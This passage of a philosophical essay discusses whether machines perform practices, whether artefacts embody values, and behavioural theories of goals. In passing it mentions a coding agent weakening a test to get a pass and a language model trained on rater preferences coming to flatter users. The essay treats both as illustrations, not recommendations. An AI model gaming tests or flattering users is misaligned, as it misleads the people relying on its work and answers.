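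The distinction is useful because, Morley thinks, machine processes and human practices may change in different ways. Her suggestions are openly speculative. A process carried out mostly by machines may be more stable than a practice, since it does not depend on many people who each do the job slightly differently. But engineers may also be able to change it faster, because they can update software sooner than people can learn a new skill. Machines can also prompt people to set standards that nobody needed before. Someone who feeds a stove with logs does not have to choose between twenty and twenty-one degrees. According to Morley, people began to ask what temperature a room should be partly because machines could keep it at a set temperature.

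Her conclusion about the factory is harder to assess because it follows directly from the definitions. If practices consist of what people do with their bodies, then a factory without people performs none, and no fact about the machines could show otherwise. Morley claims only that her conclusion is consistent with the two theories. But anyone who wanted to count machines as performers would reject the definition. A defender of the definition has to say what people contribute to a practice that machines do not.

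### What people bring to a practice

For the first volume of The Journal of Practice Theory (2025), the editors asked Thomas Alkemeyer, Silvia Gherardi and Cecily Maller what significance human beings have in practice theories. The editor-in-chief, Stanley Blue, calls this one of the main questions that divide the field. Alkemeyer defended the human practitioner most directly.

Alkemeyer (2025), in *The Subjects of Practices*, directs his criticism at other practice theorists rather than at machines. He objects that these theorists have come to treat people as mere carriers, whom a practice recruits and shapes. A restaurant kitchen looks like that only from a distance. The people in it care about the work to different degrees, cope with a late delivery and look after their own interests, and the service would collapse if nobody made an effort. Alkemeyer quotes Schatzki's formula, "no people,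 no practices; but, equally, no practices, no people". He thinks it still suggests that people and practices exist separately and then meet, whereas in his view they form each other.

One of his examples is a handball goalkeeper. People normally duck when they see a hard ball coming, but a goalkeeper has trained herself to move towards it. The aim of the game has reorganised her reflexes, and she in turn affects how the game goes. Another example is a small child with a spoon. At first the child finds the spoon hard to control, and banging it is easier than eating soup with it. With practice and a good deal of correction from adults, her hand adapts to the spoon, which becomes something to eat with. Later she can develop her own way of eating soup, or slurp on purpose to annoy her grandparents.

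On Alkemeyer's account, things have meaning for people only within some practice. A hurdle means one thing in a race, where the athlete only wants to get past it, and another in training, where the aim is to get over it well. He also insists that people bring something from one practice to another. His example is the Fosbury flop, the backwards high jump that Dick Fosbury made famous at the 1968 Olympics, which he credits to neither equipment nor the athlete alone. He explains it partly by the arrival of thick foam mats, without which landing on one's back would have been foolish, but also by Fosbury's poor results with the usual technique, his knowledge of physics, a coach who believed in the new technique, and the demand in competitive sport for ever greater heights.

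A machine that blocked handballs might have a better record than any goalkeeper, but it would never have had to unlearn ducking, and it would have no life outside the goal to draw on. Alkemeyer's account therefore partly explains what it means to say that people perform practices and things take part in them. In his sense, performing a practice includes having become someone who can do it, understanding what the things in it are for, and being able to question or change how people do it.

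Many human performances would fall short of this standard. A teenager who fries chips for a summer may never question anything about frying. Alkemeyer can reply that she could, and probably has. But then a performer is someone with certain capacities, whether or not she uses them in a given performance. Examples from sport cannot settle whether every such capacity needs a human body.

### Machines and animals as performers

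The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought it was a mistake to divide a scene into humans who act and things they act on. He used the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. One of his best-known examples is the automatic door-closer. Without one, either every visitor must remember to shut the door or somebody must employ a porter. A spring and a piston do the porter's job. They also affect the visitors, since a stiff door keeps out small children and frail adults whom a porter would have helped. Latour recommended describing porter and piston in the same terms, and called this approach symmetrical. Morley quotes Latour's description of implements as actors or, more precisely, "participants in the course of action".

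Reckwitz took the idea that things participate in practices largely from Latour, but he did not accept that they participate as people's equals. His hesitation is understandable. Treating people and things alike is a good rule for anyone who doesn't want to overlook the door-closer, but being an actant requires little more than being a cause. The recipe book is an actant too, since it is among the causes of the loaf.

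A bolder proposal is that machines can perform practices too. Smart homes are a natural test case because their heating, blinds and lights adjust themselves, which is awkward for practice theorists' usual assumption that energy use results from what people do, such as cooking, washing and keeping warm. If one applies Latour's symmetry here, people and devices can each be either the performer of a practice or part of its arrangement. A resident who turns up the heating is performing a practice, and the boiler is part of the arrangement. If the system instead warms the house before the family wakes, it is the performer and carrier of the practice, and the family is part of the arrangement.

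Kuijer explores the same possibility for laundry in *Automated artefacts as co-performers of social practices*, where the washing machine is a "co-performer" alongside people. The chapter is a thought experiment, and Kuijer concedes that existing practice theories can accommodate the idea only "with some stretching". One benefit of the idea is that it brings the designers of washing machines into the history of laundering, because their choices about what the machine does also affect what is left for its owner to do.

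Reckwitz's list shows how much stretching it takes. A person who washes shirts in a tub soaks, rubs, rinses and wrings them. A machine soaks, tumbles, rinses and spins, so it has a fair claim to the bodily activities, if a drum's movements count as bodily. Its programme holds some know-how, such as washing wool cool and turning it gently. But nothing in an ordinary machine looks like a mental activity, an emotion or a motive. The owner supplies all of these, such as the worry that a stained collar would be embarrassing at an interview, and also carries the basket. The prefix "co-" therefore matters a good deal, since the owner and the machine together do what one person used to do.

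In *What is the Place of the Human Being in Practice Theories?*, Gherardi (2025), who studies work and organisations, takes a posthumanist position, meaning that she does not start from the human being as the only source of action. She argues that the supposedly universal "human being" of European philosophy was a rational, white, Western man, and that the idea excluded many people. She does not want to attribute this man's powers to machines instead. In her view, people and technologies acquire the ability to act through their connections, rather than having fixed abilities before they interact. Who or what counts as a practitioner "will emerge from a configuration of elements within a practice".

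Gherardi's main example is platform work. A driver for a company such as Uber gets jobs from an app. Customers rate the driver, and software uses the combined ratings to rank drivers for the next job. On the usual view, the company's managers use software to manage the drivers. Kuijer's approach would suggest that the software is a co-manager. Gherardi rejects the assumption behind both descriptions that separate agents have their powers to begin with. Even the drivers' resistance, she writes, is "not only a human affair", because it also depends on the technologies around them, including moments when the software does not govern as intended.

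Suppose that drivers at an airport log off together so that the app registers a shortage and raises the fares. The trick depends on phones, pricing software and stranded passengers as much as on the drivers' wishes, but only the drivers planned it, and only they risk losing their accounts. An account of who did what ought to include this difference, and Gherardi's own concern with power seems to require it. When she writes that companies manage workers as "invisible bosses", she is singling out the company from everything it is connected with. Her approach helps correct research that looks only at what people intended, but it is much less helpful for deciding in advance whether a particular system is a practitioner, since it provides no test apart from studying each practice and seeing what emerges.

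Hoping to avoid a contest between opposing camps, Maller proposes a gradient of humanism, on which researchers can place people closer to the centre or further from it, depending on the practice and the research question. Some of her earlier work puts human bodies firmly at the centre. With Yolande Strengers, she studied migrants to Australia who had grown up with too little running water or none. When drought brought water restrictions in the early 2000s, some kept or went back to old habits, such as standing a bucket in the shower to catch water for the garden. Maller and Strengers called this "practice memory", in which a body can carry a practice for years without performing it.

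Maller now thinks that other things probably also store practices, or fragments of them, such as recipe books, photographs and old technologies in museums. This seems right for a recipe book, and describes it better than "tool" or "performer" does. A book can preserve some of the know-how of a dish that nobody has cooked for a century, which no living body can do. But there are no performances until someone cooks the dish again, and what the book left out, such as how thick a "thick" batter should be, may have been lost when the last cook died. The migrants had an advantage over the book because they needed no instructions.

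Maller departs from the human-centred view mainly on animals. In 2016 she, Strengers and a colleague suggested that pets can perform household practices, not just serve as materials in them, since they accept or refuse food, stand by the heater and make noises. Maller notes that when Reckwitz denied equal status to non-humans, he was talking only about artefacts. She still thinks that animals are clearly performers in some circumstances, but she is more guarded about artefacts, allowing that they can share in skills and meanings. She leaves others to debate whether there could be practices without any humans.

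The gradient is sensible advice about research. People should be central to a study of how families argue over the thermostat, but they needn't be central to a study of how much gas the boiler burns overnight. However, a scale for choosing what to emphasise doesn't rank the participants themselves. A historian can rightly put the mud at the centre of an account of the Battle of Waterloo without counting it among the combatants.

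### What each side means by "perform"

People who disagree about whether a washing machine performs laundering often mean different things by "performs". In Latour's sense of acting, the machine acts if the laundry would have gone differently without it. In something like Kuijer's sense, it co-performs if it carries out steps that belong to the practice and that a person would otherwise have to carry out. For Alkemeyer, a performer has learned to take part, understands what the things around her mean in the practice, and can object to how people do it. An ordinary washing machine meets Latour's and Kuijer's criteria but not Alkemeyer's, and none of the three would have much reason to dispute this.

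Morley's and Kuijer's claims are also compatible. Morley's is about processing that involves no human activity, while a washing machine runs between someone loading it and someone hanging out the shirts.

A real disagreement appears if the people leave. Suppose an accident empties a region for good, and a dark factory with ample supplies spends a year making razors that nobody will ever use. On Morley's account, the practice of making razors is no longer going on, and the machines have also lost the surrounding practices that gave their work a purpose. Someone who counts machines as carriers could answer that a practice does not end because it is useless, since a monk can still practise copying manuscripts when no one will ever read them. But the monk knows what a manuscript is, means to copy this one, and could put down his pen. If this is why his copying counts, the factory would need something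 similar to carry on a practice alone. Starting from activities instead of individual things therefore does not avoid the question of who understands and who has goals.

### Washing machines and coding agents

Calling the washing machine a practitioner would blur some explanations that practice theory is good at. Shove and her colleagues explain changes in a practice partly by what its carriers do, such as taking it up, neglecting it or dropping it for something else. A washing machine cannot drop laundry for another practice. If machines counted as carriers, the arrival of one in every home would look like a rise in the number of skilled launderers, even if fewer people knew how to remove a stain by hand. The label can also hide the people whose work a machine depends on. Gherardi points out that companies have outsourced work behind ChatGPT's training to countries such as Kenya, India and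 the Philippines, and anyone who describes the system simply as a learner is likely to forget those workers.

Refusing to call the machine a practitioner also has a drawback. If laundering is only what people do, then in many homes it now consists of sorting, pressing a button and hanging things up. This account leaves out the washing itself, the hot water and electricity, and the engineer whose default programme determines the temperature at which millions of people wash their shirts. Morley's concept of an extended process includes all of these without making the machine a practitioner. For washing machines, then, refusing the label loses little, provided that sociologists have a concept like this and use it.

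A coding agent is a harder case for Reckwitz's reason for treating people and artefacts differently. The programmer who asked for a passing test may be at lunch while the agent opens files, chooses an approach and runs the test, so she is not handling it in any ordinary sense. Its know-how comes largely from text that programmers wrote, much as a recipe book's comes from cooks, but no programmer has to read it and act on it. The agent also does some of what Shove and her colleagues expect of a practitioner, by bringing materials and competences together in a particular piece of work. It is less clear what the agent does with meanings, since one that weakens a test to get a pass may have no grasp of why programmers use tests.

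A coding agent would also be a strange carrier of a practice. Nobody has to interest it in programming or worry that it will give up, and a company can run a thousand copies one day and none the next. The model's settings do not normally change while it works, so doing a task does not change its skill unless the developers retrain it or let it keep notes. Programmers who read its code may pick up its habits, so the agent could change how people program. But that would not be enough to make it a carrier, since labour-saving devices also changed housework and are not housekeepers.

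## How an artefact can realise a value without holding it

A speed bump outside a school makes the street safer, although it has no goals and is not a practitioner. Safety is a value, so an artefact can help realise a value without pursuing anything. Some philosophers of technology think that the bump itself can embody safety, while others think that the value belongs only to the people who wanted the bump and the people who cross the road.

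### Bricks, stones and pavement

A knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one. Many people conclude that technology is neutral and that only its uses are good or bad. Philosophers seldom argue for this view explicitly, but Heyndels names the American philosopher Joseph Pitt as a clear exception.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument that artefacts do not contain values in any interesting sense, because we cannot find values by examining artefacts. Pitt asks which of the numbers on the plans of a road bridge is the value. When he looks at the finished road, he writes, "I see bricks and stones and pavement". He also asks whose values an artefact would contain. A university president may see the football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt accepts that engineers' values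 affect what they build, but he thinks this is trivial, because values affect every human decision.

The bridge was a pointed choice, because the American political theorist Langdon Winner had argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that machines and structures can "embody specific forms of power and authority". He thought this could happen in two ways. Sometimes a design settles a dispute in a community, for instance about who gets to use a place. Sometimes a technology needs a particular kind of political relationship to work at all, as Winner thought the atom bomb needs a strict chain of command. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, point out that he meant a practical need, not a logical one. Winner compared it to a car's need for wheels.

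The most famous example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* is the roughly two hundred low bridges over roads on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner claimed that Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works for decades, built them low to keep out buses, and with them the black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and one objection is that buses were not allowed on these roads anyway. Miller accepts the story for the sake of argument. Even if Moses had no such intention, a planner could do what Winner describes, and a low bridge would go on stopping buses long after its planner had died or changed his mind.

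Miller uses this durability to answer the charge of triviality. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms, and making it fully accessible now would mean digging up much of it. So the priorities of its original builders still determine who can catch a train, although many New Yorkers would choose differently today. Miller also denies that a value must be easy to see. Many people never notice that the bars dividing a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down.

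He proposes a test for identifying such values. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. The last condition is hard to meet. Bars on a bench also help elderly people to stand up, so a council can usually justify them in another way, which leaves the test inconclusive.

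Much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of "value". For Pitt, a value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. For Miller, it is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Pitt is surely right that no bench endorses anything, but this shows only that benches do not hold values. Someone can accept this and still say that a council built a bench to keep certain people off it, and that the bench does keep them off.

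Pitt also worries that people who find values in machines will blame the machines for their own actions. Miller replies that calling machines neutral is an equally convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that he had dealt only with technical matters.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue in *Can technology embody values?* that an artefact embodies a value if its designed features can contribute to that value, in suitable circumstances, because someone designed it for that value. A sea dike embodies safety because its builders meant it to protect people from floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, however well-meaning its designer, because it does not help the patient.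 The value also has to come from the artefact's own physical features. Miller gives the example of a rare stamp, which is valuable but does not embody a value through its rarity, because rarity is not a physical property.

On this account, we can distinguish the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies, and the value it realises in use. Suppose a council puts a speed bump outside a school, intending to make the street safer and quieter. Drivers who cross the bump slowly, as the council expects, are less likely to hit a child, but lorries clatter over it all night even when driven carefully. So the bump embodies safety but not quiet. Then some drivers start avoiding the jolt by putting two wheels on the pavement, where the children walk. In use, the bump now realises neither value, and the street may be more dangerous than before.

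The distinction helps the council choose a remedy. The bump's design is safe if drivers use it properly, so the council could fine those who mount the pavement. Reducing the noise requires a different bump. If the bump turns out to delay ambulances, the council may have to design for a value it had not considered, such as prompt medical help.

An artefact embodies a value, in this sense, if it can realise that value by design. Its realised value, as Kroes and van de Poel call it, is what it actually brings about, whether or not anyone planned it. This distinction is a good reason not to judge artefacts only by intentions or only by results. A council that made a speed bump out of foam could have the same good intentions as one that made it out of asphalt, but the foam bump wouldn't slow cars. And a single crash caused by a drunk driver would not make a well-designed bump unsafe.

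The account is less convincing about regular harms that nobody intended. Ibo van de Poel considers a recommender system, the software that selects what people see next on a website. This one keeps showing users material that confirms what they already think. Its designers only meant to serve their customers, so on his account it does not embody untruth, even if it regularly spreads untruth. He is reluctant to drop the reference to intentions, because then the bread knife would embody killing. Instead, he argues that once a harm becomes regular, the designers have a duty to prevent it, and that until they do, the system fails to embody the opposite, positive value. This rightly holds the designers responsible. Still, it is odd that two recommender systems with the same code and the same effects could embody different values because only one had a malicious designer.

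### What changes when the artefact adapts

In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to AI systems. He counts the people who operate such a system and the rules they follow as parts of it, along with the technology. If a hospital uses a program to decide which patients doctors should see first, the system also includes the nurses who consult the program and the rule about when they may overrule it. Unlike older technical systems, AI systems also contain artificial agents and what he calls technical norms. Artificial agents adapt and act without step-by-step instructions, and technical norms are the rules in computer code that govern them.

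The whole system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of the parts that people designed for it, even if some parts don't embody the value themselves. The hospital might make its system fairer by changing the rule about overruling the program, without changing the program itself. Van de Poel thinks researchers have concentrated too much on building ethics into artificial agents and have neglected the rest of the system.

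He thinks artificial agents can embody values, as dikes do, but cannot embed values in other things, because embedding requires intentions. People can have values of their own and embed values in things, but he considers it a category mistake to say that people embody values in this sense, since nobody designed them.

Unlike a speed bump, which keeps its shape until it wears down, an artificial agent can change its behaviour. This may help it to protect people in a situation that its designers never imagined. But it may also adapt until it no longer promotes the value, in which case van de Poel would say that it has disembodied the value. Agents that learn their values from their surroundings start with none and may pick up bad ones. He recommends limiting how far agents can adapt, and having people monitor and redesign them. He admits that this looks paradoxical, because systems that need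 less day-to-day human help turn out to need continuous human oversight. In his later *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, he again argues that self-learning makes AI systems harder to control.

Longo and Coeckelbergh see a similar difference in politics. A critic can measure a low bridge and work out which vehicles it will stop. But operators and user behaviour constantly recalibrate the algorithms that select social media posts, so there may be no settled arrangement to measure.

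A language model's settings normally stay fixed while it works, so the difficulty arises mainly in training, where developers design the scoring but not the individual settings. If the developers reward honest answers and the model gives honest answers as a result, we can reasonably say that it embodies honesty, although this stretches the idea of a designed feature. But if the people who score the answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, training might produce a model that flatters users. That model would not embody honesty, even though its developers intended it to, just as the bad pacemaker does not embody well-being.

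### Values without the designer's intentions

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that accounts based on intentions make an artefact's values very hard to know. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local, fashionable or pleasant to touch, and the chair will look the same in each case. Documents sometimes record the reason. But if another manufacturer copies the chair exactly, for a completely different purpose, the two chairs may embody different values, and it is unclear whose intentions should count.

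Klenk also objects that these accounts fix an artefact's values at the design stage. An artefact can stop embodying a value if it stops working, but it cannot gain a new one, because nobody can change what its designers had in mind. Yet people often find new uses for artefacts. One of Klenk's examples is the portable cassette player, which some people used to listen to religious sermons. Values can also change. *Value Change and Technological Design* mentions designers or users who learn that a technology has unexpected effects on health. Builders installed asbestos, for example, to protect people from fire, but it turned out to harm their health.

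Van de Poel can answer part of this. He treats an artefact as a physical object together with a use plan, as Houkes and Vermaas do. Users who work out a new use and teach it to others have therefore redesigned the artefact, even without changing the physical object. This explains how the cassette player could gain a value. But it does not make values easier to discover, because we would have to find out what both the designers and the users intended.

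Klenk's own account starts from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment offers an animal. A chair affords sitting if it is the right height for the person. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome or oppose. If we have reason to oppose it, the value is negative. A rifle makes it likely that someone who tries to kill will succeed, so it embodies a negative value whatever its designer hoped for. Affordances also depend on the user. A car's seat belt protects an adult but may lie across a small child's neck, so it can embody safety for the adult but not for the child. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also finds the account based on designed properties inadequate and sides with Klenk.

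The account may attribute too many values to artefacts, since people can do almost anything with almost any object. Klenk discusses a comic film about a murderer who takes years to kill someone with a spoon. He accepts that killing is one of a spoon's affordances. To explain why spoons are not as bad as rifles, he asks how many people gain the ability to kill, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. He concedes that nobody is likely to define "normal" without making value judgements.

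Klenk and van de Poel would disagree about whether an artefact can embody a value by accident. If careless road workers left a ridge of tarmac outside another school, and it slowed the traffic as well as the council's bump does, Klenk would say that both embody safety because both help children to cross, while van de Poel would say that only the bump does. A parent choosing a route to school should prefer Klenk's account, but anyone investigating whether the council has done its job will need van de Poel's. Klenk allows that intentions and affordances might both give artefacts values.

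### Artefacts as realizers

The more an account relies on effects, the less it can say about artefacts in particular, since a tree that fell across the road would slow the traffic too. Vaccari and Parente (2025), in *Artefacts as Realizers*, rely on effects most. They complain that philosophers have concentrated on what artefacts are for and neglected most of what they do. They propose to treat an artefact as a "realizer", a physical structure that brings about effects, and to call those effects its "realizations".

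In their main example, a man called John opens a good bottle of wine for his father-in-law, whom he wants to impress and whose money he hopes to get. Vaccari and Parente think that nothing about the corkscrew determines whether its function is to open the wine, to impress the guest or to show how well John is doing. Opening bottles is one of its many possible effects, and we call it the function because people have repeated it until everyone recognises it. Similarly, a machine that drills holes in sheet metal for submarines helps to produce the holes, the submarine and the operator's boredom.

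This approach makes it easy to include effects that nobody intended. On van de Poel's account, it was hard to blame the recommender system for spreading untruth. Vaccari and Parente count the untruth among the system's realizations, along with the sales. They also include effects that matter only when they add up, such as the pollution from millions of discarded yoghurt pots that each do little harm.

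We cannot tell what an artefact ought to do from its effects alone, since a corkscrew that crumbles the cork has effects too. Vaccari and Parente reply that standards come from practices, which use some of an object's powers and suppress others. People who serve wine want the cork out in one piece, so a corkscrew that crumbles it is a bad one.

They then imagine a hammer abandoned in a forest. It still has its weight and shape, and it can shelter insects and fungi. They describe these effects as independent of human intention and social practice, but soon afterwards they write that the effects in all their examples are "inseparable from the practices in which they are embedded". These statements cannot both be true of the hammer. The best repair is to say that only the standards for judging an artefact depend on practices. The hammer could shelter insects even if nobody practised carpentry,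 but it can be a good or bad hammer only because carpentry or something like it exists.

The most serious worry, which Vaccari and Parente raise themselves, is that if a realizer is anything that has effects, then everything from a subatomic particle to a galaxy is one, and the theory is trivial. They set this worry aside because they are applying the theory only to artefacts. But that restriction doesn't resolve it, since calling a corkscrew a realizer would still mean only that it has effects.

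Vaccari and Parente try to distinguish artefacts from other things that realise values. They say that artefacts last, hold together as systems, and produce effects that are consistent but can vary. A human heart meets all these conditions, though it isn't an artefact. They also suggest that artefacts mediate within human practices, which is more promising. But a river plays that role in angling without being an artefact, and an abandoned hammer is still an artefact even though it no longer plays that role for anyone.

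The theory works better as a method than as a definition. Vaccari and Parente recommend asking what a given artefact contributed to a given effect in a given context. If accidents outside the school have fallen by half, we can ask how much of the fall is due to the speed bump and how much to the new crossing patrol. The answer may surprise even people who already knew that speed bumps have effects.

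### A recipe book, a seat belt and a language model

If a recipe book's author marks every dish that contains nuts, the book embodies safety as long as readers can rely on the marks, and it realises safety when someone with an allergy eats dinner unharmed. A seat belt doesn't need a reader, because once someone fastens it, it protects even a passenger who is asleep.

A language model that developers have trained to be honest can realise honesty even when it answers a question they never anticipated. It can also argue well for honesty. Van de Poel adopts a classification by the philosopher James Moor, in which some machines represent values and reason about them, while full ethical agents would also have consciousness, free will and intentionality. Something can represent a value without caring about it, as a referees' handbook does with fairness. A successful con man can probably also explain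 honesty well without caring about it.

None of these accounts requires an artefact to care about the value, which may matter only to someone else. An artefact can embody a value because of what its designers wanted and how it helps achieve that, or because of what it enables people to do. It can be a realizer just by having effects.

These accounts do not show that AI systems cannot care, either. People who hold a value often promote it too, and an AI system might do both. Vaccari and Parente deny that artefacts have agency "in a strict sense", and van de Poel denies that artificial agents have intentions, but neither denial follows from what they say about values. Van de Poel required from the start that his account keep people and AI systems distinct, partly to do justice to human autonomy. That is a reasonable aim, but his account cannot then also serve as evidence for the distinction.

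## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

A falling branch and a homing torpedo can both sink a boat, but only the torpedo changes course when the boat does. Some scientists and philosophers think that a system has a goal if and only if its behaviour reliably steers towards some end, as the torpedo's does. On this view, it doesn't matter what the system is made of, who made it or whether it has feelings.

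### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes the project as a failure that led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study objects only by their inputs and outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but thought that purpose was a physiological fact in voluntary action. When someone decides to drink a glass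 of water, for example, she selects that purpose and the movements follow without her choosing which muscles to contract or how much.

They did not think that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave purposelessly. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. People can use a gun to hit a target, but they can also fire it at random. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

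The torpedo differs from the gun because it uses negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and it steers to reduce the error. If the correction is too strong, a machine overshoots, corrects too far the other way and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass, the hand swings further as it gets closer to the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. They saw the similarity as a good reason to analyse machines and organisms in the same way.

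Their account is slightly inconsistent about fast movements. They classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too quick for the snake to correct its aim, but they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. They were clearer in answering the old objection that teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, makes a later event cause an earlier one. A torpedo turns because of the signals reaching it at that moment, so its behaviour can be purposeful and still follow ordinary causal laws.

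### Persistence and plasticity

It is difficult to define a goal as a relation to an object, because the object may be missing. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse there.

Later philosophers looked instead at how behaviour changes with circumstances. R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. Ernest Nagel added persistence, its ability to make up for disturbances and keep to its end. A chess program shows both. If its opponent defends against one attack, it prepares another, and if it loses a bishop, it plays on with its remaining pieces. The cat would also count, because it would follow a mouse whichever way the mouse ran.

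A thermostat is persistent but not very plastic. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer, but if the boiler breaks, it has no other way of warming the room. In 1947 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a more flexible machine, the Homeostat. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as having four interconnected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents in which the whole could resist outside disturbances.

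A marble in a bowl also seems to pass the behavioural test for having a goal, since it rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there if nudged. Nagel answered that, in a goal-directed system, the condition that drifts and the process that corrects it must be able to vary independently. A boiler with a loose wire can run in a hot room, but a marble on the slope of a bowl is necessarily pushed back down. This requirement excludes the marble, but it means we need to know how a system works, as well as what it does, to tell whether it has a goal.

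### Jonas and the torpedo

Hans Jonas thought that a thermostat serves the householder's purpose without having a purpose of its own, and he said much the same about the torpedo. It carries out the purpose of the people who fired it, who want the ship sunk. If it misses, they have failed, but nothing has gone badly for the torpedo.

The cyberneticists had already answered another critic, the philosopher Richard Taylor. Two of the 1943 paper's three authors complained that Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly everything in it. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) imagined a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were guiding it instead of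 a human driver. The man would have the same reason to jump out of the way in both cases.

Jonas could say that whoever sent the car had the purpose. That is harder to say when a machine endangers the people who sent it. Suppose a torpedo that steers towards propeller noise loses the enemy ship and heads back to the submarine that fired it. Its guidance is working perfectly, but nobody on board wants this, so the torpedo is no longer carrying out the crew's purpose. The crew wanted to sink an enemy ship, but the designers had to settle for something that steers towards the loudest propeller. To predict where the torpedo will go, the crew should consider what it is steering towards rather than what they wanted.

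This shows that the end in the torpedo's behaviour can differ from the end in anyone's mind. The torpedo may still lack that end in Jonas's sense, because he thought that a thing has a purpose only if something matters to it. The behavioural sense is enough for the crew, who need to get out of the way, but it leaves open whether missing is bad for the torpedo.

### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

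Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it should, so we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven even if we don't know what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give an everyday example of the intentional stance. A driver who sees a pedestrian walking straight up to a crossing infers that the pedestrian wants to cross, which is much quicker than calculating the pedestrian's future position from leg movements. They call anything an agent if it interacts with its environment and it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. On this definition, a robot can be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal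 when its owner recycles it. There is also no exact point at which a machine that engineers keep improving becomes an agent.

Dennett argued that goals are more than convenient fictions, even if usefulness is the test for attributing them. He imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by an enormous calculation, and the human's success looks like magic to it. The Martian has missed that the husband would probably have arrived with wine even if the nearest shop had been shut or the usual road closed. The particles would have moved differently in each case, but the same prediction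 would have come true.

In his later essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett connected this with data compression. A list of a million digits contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the list itself. "Repeat 01 half a million times" is such a description. The pattern can have exceptions, as long as listing them takes less space than the description saves. It exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real in this way, because ascribing them picks out real regularities in behaviour. He also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same untidy behaviour, each good for prediction, with no further fact to decide between them.

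### Companies as a test case

A theory that ignores what a system consists of should apply to organisations as well as machines. Korinek and Balwit treat a business as pursuing profit, a university as advancing research and education, and a government as pursuing the safety and well-being of its citizens. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who together developed a theory of group agency, think some groups really are agents. According to Fourie, List argues that our social theories represent suitably organised firms, courts and states as goal-directed, and that we could not make sense of their behaviour otherwise.

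List and Pettit's work on voting shows that working out a company's goals is not as simple as adding together those of its members. Suppose a bakery has three directors, who agree that it should buy a new oven only if the oven is both safe and affordable. Anna thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is safe but too expensive, and Carla thinks it is affordable but unsafe. If they vote separately on safety and affordability, and the company follows the results, it will buy the oven, although two of the three directors think it should not. Someone who wants to predict what the bakery will do needs to know its decision procedure and its past commitments, as well as what each director thinks.

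Fourie also reports a long-running dispute about what such procedures achieve. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts and intentions of individuals into decisions of the corporation itself. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the corporation's members. He said that only people have conscious minds in which intentions literally reside, and that a company has only "as if" intentions. Searle makes a similar claim about computers.

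Someone who thinks that goals are patterns in behaviour can point out that a company may pursue the same market for fifty years while its entire staff changes, so the pattern outlasts any director's intentions. This suggests that a goal need not belong to any one mind. But it doesn't show that there could be goals without any minds, because almost all of a company's flexibility comes from people who have goals of their own. Companies are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that machines have goals.

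If behaviour alone is enough for having goals, too many social systems may also qualify. The market for bread, for instance, reliably leads people to economise after a bad harvest, despite many kinds of disturbance. List can exclude the market because he also requires an agent to have the right internal states, but this makes his theory more demanding than one based only on patterns in behaviour.

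### Scoring a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure of how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it or away from it. We guess that the mouse wants the cheese, and express the guess as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We then ask how much better this guess predicts the mouse's movements than a coin toss does.

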